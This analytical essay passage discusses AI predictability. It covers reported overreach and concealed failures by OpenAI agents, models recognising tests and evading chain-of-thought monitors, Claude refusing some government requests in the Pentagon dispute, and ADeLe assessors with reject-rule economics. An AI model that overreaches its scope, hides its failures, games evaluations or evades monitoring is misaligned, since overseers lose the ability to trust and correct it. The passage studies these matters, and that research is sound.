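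OpenAI's complaint about scope was mainly about compliance, though better forecasts might still have helped. If OpenAI had known which tasks led GPT-6.1 Astra to overreach, it could have released the model with a reject rule that withheld those tasks. But if they were mostly long and difficult, as the link with persistence suggests, the rule would have withheld the work the model was meant to do.

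The complaint about misreporting has more to do with predictability. People and assessors both learn where a system fails by seeing its failures. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and conceals half of those failures. The records then show a failure rate of 5% instead of 10%, and an assessor trained on them learns to treat 50 failures as successes. If the agent conceals its most serious failures, the assessor will be worst at predicting those.

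### When models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got results that rank the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations, which put no real systems at risk, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack. The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so both results may be correct. But a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected the newer model to be safer in the institute's simulations too.

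A perfect test result also leaves some uncertainty. If an agent stays within its scope in 100 independent runs, its true rate of overreach could still be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 100 runs about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. OpenAI has begun to test on this scale, running a simulation for GPT-6 Astra based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Such a simulation is a good guide to future behaviour only if people keep giving the agent similar work.

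All of this assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in use, which may not be true if it can tell the difference. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised an evaluation in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A simple model shows how much this could distort a forecast. Let v be the rate at which an agent overreaches when it believes the work is real, and r the share of test runs that it recognises as tests. If it always behaves well in the runs it recognises, testers will observe a rate of

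v × (1 − r)

If the observed rate is 1% and the agent recognises 41.1% of tests, the rate in real use is 1.7%. If it recognises 95% of tests, the real rate is 20%. The error therefore stays small until the agent recognises nearly every test.

This partly supports OpenAI's result. If GPT-6 Astra recognised only 41.1% of the runs in OpenAI's scope test, the other runs should have revealed any strong tendency to overreach, and OpenAI saw none. But Apollo's figure comes from different tests and counts only recognition that researchers could detect. Thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra also recognises tests silently, in which case r could be much higher. Even a high r would not prove the results wrong, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

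Developers have looked for such behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, but this method is becoming less dependable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Monitoring only a model's actions has held up better, and according to Forkast it worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that blocks unauthorised actions does not depend on the model's honesty or on a forecast made before use, but it has to be fast enough to stop them.

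### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply

Before their dispute, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the American military and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two it kept barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement.

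Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a statement in February 2026. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, and that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* adds that he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable.

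On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work. The government has usually applied this label to companies connected with foreign adversaries.

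The Pentagon's argument was also about predictability. The PJ Media opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. According to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

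This argument is stronger against those refusals than against Anthropic's two restrictions. An officer who has read the restrictions knows that Claude is unavailable for an autonomous weapon and can look for another system, but an analyst who asks for a threat assessment has no reason to expect a refusal. Anthropic had built a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, to handle more national security work. If Claude Gov still refused legitimate requests, further training and testing might have made it more dependable without lifting either restriction. Hegseth found, however, that no measure less intrusive than removal was reasonably available.

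### How the courts ruled

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and two courts ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under one of them, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that this law did not cover a company that openly enforced limits in its contract. She also concluded that the government had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). If she is right, uncertainty about Claude's behaviour was not the main reason for the sanctions.

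On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The majority also found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

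On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. That reading is a serious worry for anyone who wants systems with clear operating ranges, because if a supplier trains a model to decline work it does badly, the government might treat that reject rule as manipulation.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Both decisions were based on procurement law and free speech, and neither settled whether today's AI is reliable enough to control a weapon.

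### What weapons rules ask for

The Pentagon's own standard, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons but requires a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it.

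The directive therefore requires both predictability and compliance, and it limits each attack to something like an operating range. A language model that sometimes ignored its limits should fail this review, whatever Anthropic's contract allowed. But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it, and a senior official can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" cannot be sure that the present standard will last.

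In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to adopt binding international rules prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The Red Cross argues that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can do neither. A weapon that performs well on average still poses this problem if its errors could fall on anyone.

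The Red Cross considers predictability necessary but not enough to make a weapon acceptable. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable they are, and to limit where, for how long and against what targets armies may use other autonomous weapons.

### Was predictability the real reason?

Amodei used the word "reliable", which covers more than predictability. A weapon that mistakes too many civilians for soldiers performs too poorly to be fit for use, even if its makers can foresee the mistakes. His offer to work on reliability does not show whether poor performance or unpredictability worried him more, and the two are hard to separate in a weapon. A commander might hold the weapon back in situations where its mistakes were foreseeable, but would have to keep a person in charge of every attack if they were not.

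Concerns about reliability cannot explain the restriction on surveillance, because a model that monitored Americans without error would threaten their privacy more than one that often failed. Anthropic's refusal therefore rested partly on a judgement about what governments should do with AI, and better forecasting would not remove that objection.

The dispute also shows that whether a model counts as compliant depends on who sets the limits. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its assigned scope. Claude was keeping to Anthropic's limits when the Pentagon complained that it would not do what commanders wanted. Making a model more compliant does not settle whether it should obey its developer or its customer when they disagree.

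### Safety cases before training

Both companies held back systems they had already trained. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed going further by having developers prepare a safety case before they begin a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The proposal makes sense after an incident during training, because a check before release would have come too late.

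The difficulty is that the system does not yet exist. Developers can forecast one thing about it quite well, which is its average error in predicting text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the error, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the smaller models. Since b is negative, the error falls towards c as computing grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

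Predicting what a model can do from this error is harder. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance rises from 80% to 90%, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 35%. At 99%, it reaches 90%. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If they are right, developers might be able to forecast some of these jumps by measuring the steps. But a developer has to know beforehand which task to measure, and the dangerous ability may be one that nobody thought to test.

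No comparable curve exists for compliance. In OpenAI's scope test, the rate of overreach fell from 48% to zero between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to meet the company's standard on scope. A forecast that extended the earlier improvement would have been wrong within a month. Outlook Business reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it is becoming harder to understand what more capable models can do and does not assume greater intelligence will bring better alignment.

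A safety case written before training will therefore have to rely heavily on containment. It might commit the developer to keeping the model off the internet and to stopping a run within a few minutes of an alert, which would have made a difference on 20 September. The developer can test those measures beforehand with an existing model, but it still needs to estimate a rough upper limit on the new model's abilities, because a barrier that holds one model may not hold a much stronger one. It can reduce this uncertainty by pausing training at intervals to test the model and revise the safety case.

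### The argument from rivalry

Hegseth put the opposing case bluntly in a January 2026 strategy memo, arguing that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On this view, a country that waits for predictable weapons may have to fight an enemy that did not. After the September ruling, his department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would "NEVER compromise on national security".

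AI companies make a similar argument about each other. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival can step in quickly, as OpenAI did in the Pentagon dispute. Within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

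Some people who share Hegseth's aim disagree about how to achieve it. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

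Competition is a weak argument against OpenAI's decision, because the company lost at most 47 days and had another new model on sale the day after it announced the cancellation. It is a stronger argument against holding back weapons, which might take years to become reliable enough. But an army gains nothing from fielding a weapon first if the weapon attacks its own troops or ignores an order to stop. Hegseth's comparison of the risks of delay with those of imperfect alignment requires forecasting how often the weapon would fail and in what circumstances.

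## Predicting success task by task and weighing it against accuracy

A buyer with a good enough assessor can keep a capable system and withhold the tasks it would probably get wrong. How much performance anyone has to give up therefore depends on how good assessors are.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for building assessors that work across many kinds of task. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Eight of the ADeLe researchers also wrote the proposal that predictability should come first.

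### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

ADeLe starts by rating tasks on 18 scales, each measuring how much of one thing a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for working out what other people believe and level 0 for arithmetic.

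Rating the questions by hand would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. People can therefore understand the scales, but evidence that the scales capture what makes a question hard for a machine has to come from the forecasts.

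Next, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions and built an ability profile for each. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the science demand, and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against the level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's time horizon is similar, but uses the length of the task instead of the level of demand.

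Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If testers repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. An average changes with the mix of tasks, as Burnell and colleagues illustrated with their extra easy trials, so the profile avoids this problem.

A profile can already give a rough forecast. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

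For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a separate assessor for each model. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly, before the model sees the question. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, but someone must first run the model on the rated questions, and another model must rate each new task.

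### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors first on questions held out from every task, then on whole held-out tasks, and finally on whole held-out benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict success from the text of each question. This training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model assessed. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. For calibration error, lower is better.

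| Questions | ADeLe discrimination | ADeLe calibration error | Text-based discrimination | Text-based calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Predicting the model's average success rate for every question would give a discrimination of only 0.5, but it would be well calibrated on familiar tasks. ADeLe's low calibration error on those tasks is therefore less impressive than its discrimination. Its low error on new benchmarks is a stronger result, because an average from familiar tasks is a poor estimate of success on unfamiliar questions.

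More accurate models were not always easier to predict. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, answered 84% correctly. But on new benchmarks, discrimination was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the assessor few examples of the strongest models failing. If they are right, the same problem will recur whenever models become too strong for the available tests. They suggest extending the scales with a second set of levels from 5 to 10+.

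### New tasks, new models and rare failures

The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 matters because people often want a forecast for tasks on which nobody has tested the system. Zhou and colleagues expect questions with a wider range of demands to close much of the gap. An earlier study, *100 instances is all you need* (2024), found that all the assessors tested did significantly worse on unfamiliar data.

That study mainly addressed another problem, that an assessor trained on one model's results may not suit the next model. Its solution is to build a general assessor from the results of many older models, then run the new model on a small set of reference questions to see how it differs from the older ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it works best if the new model fails in ways earlier models did.

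Buyers can also compare models and assessors as pairs, and the best pair may not include the most accurate model. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for comparing such pairs, starts with 492 of them, combining 41 language models with 12 simple assessors.

Agents are harder to assess because their later steps depend on what they find along the way, so ratings made at the start may miss what makes a task hard. ADeLe's questions are text with answers that can be marked right or wrong, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them involve interaction or changing plans. Someone could run an assessor before each step, but it would need training data from similar points in earlier tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which studies how AI systems tend to behave as well as what they can do, also uses ADeLe's ratings to train assessors that predict risk before a model answers, but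 good forecasts for single answers would not guarantee the same for long tasks.

When failures are rare, an assessor has few of them to learn from, even in a set as large as ADeLe's, and a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Suppose an assessor catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If a fifth of all tasks fail, about four flags in five are right. If one task in 1,000 fails, only about one flag in 68 is right, and staff may start to ignore the flags.

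Finally, no assessor can predict randomness in the system itself. The Princeton results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for agents. If p is the chance of success on a task, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and the lowest expected Brier score is p(1 − p). If an agent's average consistency is C, the lowest average score for an assessor that sees only the task is therefore

(1 − C) / 4

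For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, C was 0.60, so this minimum is 0.10, half the score of the agent's own confidence ratings. An outside assessor could hardly do better than 0.10. The true minimum is probably a little higher, because a few runs per task do not capture all the randomness.

### A reject rule for GPT-3

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with a simple assessor. The experiment used four versions of GPT-3, now obsolete, to tidy up data. In a typical task, the model had to convert a date such as "Jul 2nd, 2019" into a standard format, sometimes after seeing up to ten worked examples.

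The assessor was a random forest of 100 trees. Its inputs were the size of the model and simple features of the text, such as whether it contained an @ sign or started with a digit. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.135, compared with roughly 0.24 for always predicting GPT-3's average success rate. GPT-3's own probabilities did slightly better, at 0.110, but they are available only after running the model. The assessor needs only about 1,450 simple comparisons per forecast, so it can be used to avoid running GPT-3 on tasks it would probably fail.

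The researchers then withheld every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This removed 5,114 of 11,118 failures (46%) and 226 of 13,707 correct answers (1.6%, though the paper gives about 1.5%). The table shows these counts per 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 55.2% |
| Withheld | 0.9 | 20.6 | 4.2% |
| Kept | 54.3 | 24.2 | 69.2% |

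The rule raised the share of right answers by 14 percentage points, although GPT-3 itself had not improved. Users would receive slightly fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones. Of the roughly 78 answers kept, 24 were still wrong, so using them unchecked would be unsafe. The assessor's forecasts for the withheld tasks were also too low, since GPT-3 got 4.2% of those tasks right when every forecast was below 1%.

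Zhou and colleagues point out in their proposal for predictable AI that a stricter rule would further raise the share of correct answers among those kept, but would also discard more correct answers. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be.

### When a less accurate system is worth more

Suppose a company can use one of two systems. It earns 1 for each task done correctly and loses L for each error that nobody flags. Passing a task to a person costs 0.5, and we assume for now that it earns nothing.

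System A is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, so the company uses all its answers. On average, a task is worth

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × L = 0.90 − 0.10L

System B is right only 80% of the time, but its assessor flags every failure and nothing else. The company passes the flagged 20% to a person, so a task is worth

0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.70

B is worth more when 0.70 > 0.90 − 0.10L, that is, when L > 2. The company should choose the less accurate system if an unflagged error costs more than twice what a success earns.

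Real assessors make mistakes. Suppose B's assessor catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes:

- The company uses 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 correct answers per task.
- It passes on 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 failures and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 successes, at a cost of 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095.
- It misses 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 failures, at a cost of 0.05L.

B is then worth 0.76 − 0.095 − 0.05L, or 0.665 − 0.05L. It beats A when 0.05L is greater than 0.235, so L has to exceed 4.7.

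The result depends on what happens to tasks that the company passes on. If the person completes each one and the company earns the usual 1, passing a task brings in 0.5 overall. With a perfect assessor, B is then worth 0.90 and beats A whenever errors cost anything. With the imperfect one, B is worth 0.855 − 0.05L and beats A when L exceeds 0.9. A company with skilled staff available therefore has much more reason to choose B than one whose customers leave when the system declines their request.

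If passing a task earns nothing, the same costs also set the reject rule. The company should use an answer if its predicted chance of being right, p, satisfies

p − (1 − p)L > −0.5, or p > (L − 0.5) / (L + 1)

The company should withhold tasks with less than a 50% chance of success when L is 2, and those with less than about an 86% chance when L is 10. The 1% threshold in the GPT-3 experiment would suit a company only if an error cost barely more than passing the task on.

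### How good the assessor has to be

B's assessor has to catch more than half of B's failures, or B will let through at least as many errors as A and also get fewer tasks right. Catching 75% while wrongly flagging only 5% of successes is hard. As a rough estimate, if the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, an assessor with ADeLe's discrimination on familiar tasks, 0.84, would catch only about 40% of failures while wrongly flagging 5% of successes. With the 0.75 ADeLe achieves on new benchmarks, it would catch about 25%. Under the same assumption, the rule in the GPT-3 experiment would have caught 43% of failures, close to the actual 46%.

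With ADeLe's 0.84, the company could catch 75% of failures by flagging more tasks, but it would also flag about 23% of successes. B would then beat A only when L was above about 9, and at that point both systems are worth roughly nothing. So an assessor with general scales for many kinds of task is not yet good enough to justify choosing B in this example, though a specialised one trained on a company's own forms or invoices might be.

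Predictability compares better if the company can add an assessor to A instead of switching to B. An assessor can't predict A's errors if they are purely random. But suppose they follow a pattern, and an assessor catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 5% of successes. Per task, the company then uses 0.855 correct answers, pays 0.06 to pass on 0.12 flagged tasks, and misses 0.025 failures. A with the assessor is worth 0.795 − 0.025L, which is more than A alone when L exceeds 1.4.

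| Option | Worth per task | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 − 0.10L | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| B, perfect assessor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, imperfect assessor | 0.665 − 0.05L | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.165 |
| A, imperfect assessor | 0.795 − 0.025L | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.545 |

If the assessors for A and B are equally good, A is better at every L because it is more accurate, so B has an advantage only if A's failures are harder to predict than B's.

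### What "priority" means for A and B

A strict ranking that puts predictability first would choose B whatever an error costs. If L is 1, this is a mistake even with a perfect assessor, because the company gives up 0.10 per task. The mistake is larger with the imperfect assessor. B still ranks first on predictability, with a best possible Brier score of about 0.078 against 0.09 for A, but A is worth more at any L below 4.7.

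A minimum level of predictability might require that no more than 5% of unflagged answers are wrong. A alone fails this test at 10%, and B with the imperfect assessor fails at about 6%. B with the perfect assessor passes, as does A with its own assessor, at under 3%. If L is 10, the rule keeps the company from using A alone, which would lose money. If L is 1 and no assessor is available, the rule still keeps the company from using A, even though A would be worth 0.80 per task. A minimum therefore makes sense only where errors are known to be expensive.

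If L is 5, A is worth 0.40, the same as a system that is right only 60% of the time but has every failure flagged. Perfect warnings are then worth 30 percentage points of accuracy. If L is 2, they are worth only 10 points.

### What the calculation leaves out

An average counts ten losses of 1 the same as one loss of 10. This works for refunds but not for deaths or for a deleted archive with no copy. Someone who wants less than a 1% chance of one such error in 1,000 tasks needs an unflagged error rate below 1 in 100,000. The rates for A and the imperfect version of B are thousands of times higher. Backups, or a ban on irreversible actions, would help more than switching between A and B.

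Errors may also affect many users at once, as insurers fear. The imperfect version of B lets through half as many errors as A, but those errors may share a cause, such as a kind of form the assessor has never seen. The pattern that makes B's failures predictable can also make them happen at the same time. But once someone notices the pattern, a new rule can stop the errors everywhere.

The company that chooses the system may not bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose each error causes a total loss of 4, of which the company bears 1.6 and customers bear the rest. The company chooses A, which is worth 0.74 to it, over the perfect version of B, which is worth 0.70. But A is worth only 0.50 when everyone's losses are counted. Negligence law gave the heating company a similar reason to avoid forecasts.

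The company may also not know L in advance. Suppose nine errors in ten cause a loss of 1 and the tenth causes a loss of 21. A typical error's loss of 1 favours A, but the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3, which favours B with a perfect assessor. A company that has seen only a few errors has probably seen none of the large losses and so will underestimate L. B with a perfect assessor is worth 0.70 whatever L is, but with an imperfect assessor its value depends on L and on the catch rate, which the company has to estimate from the same few errors.
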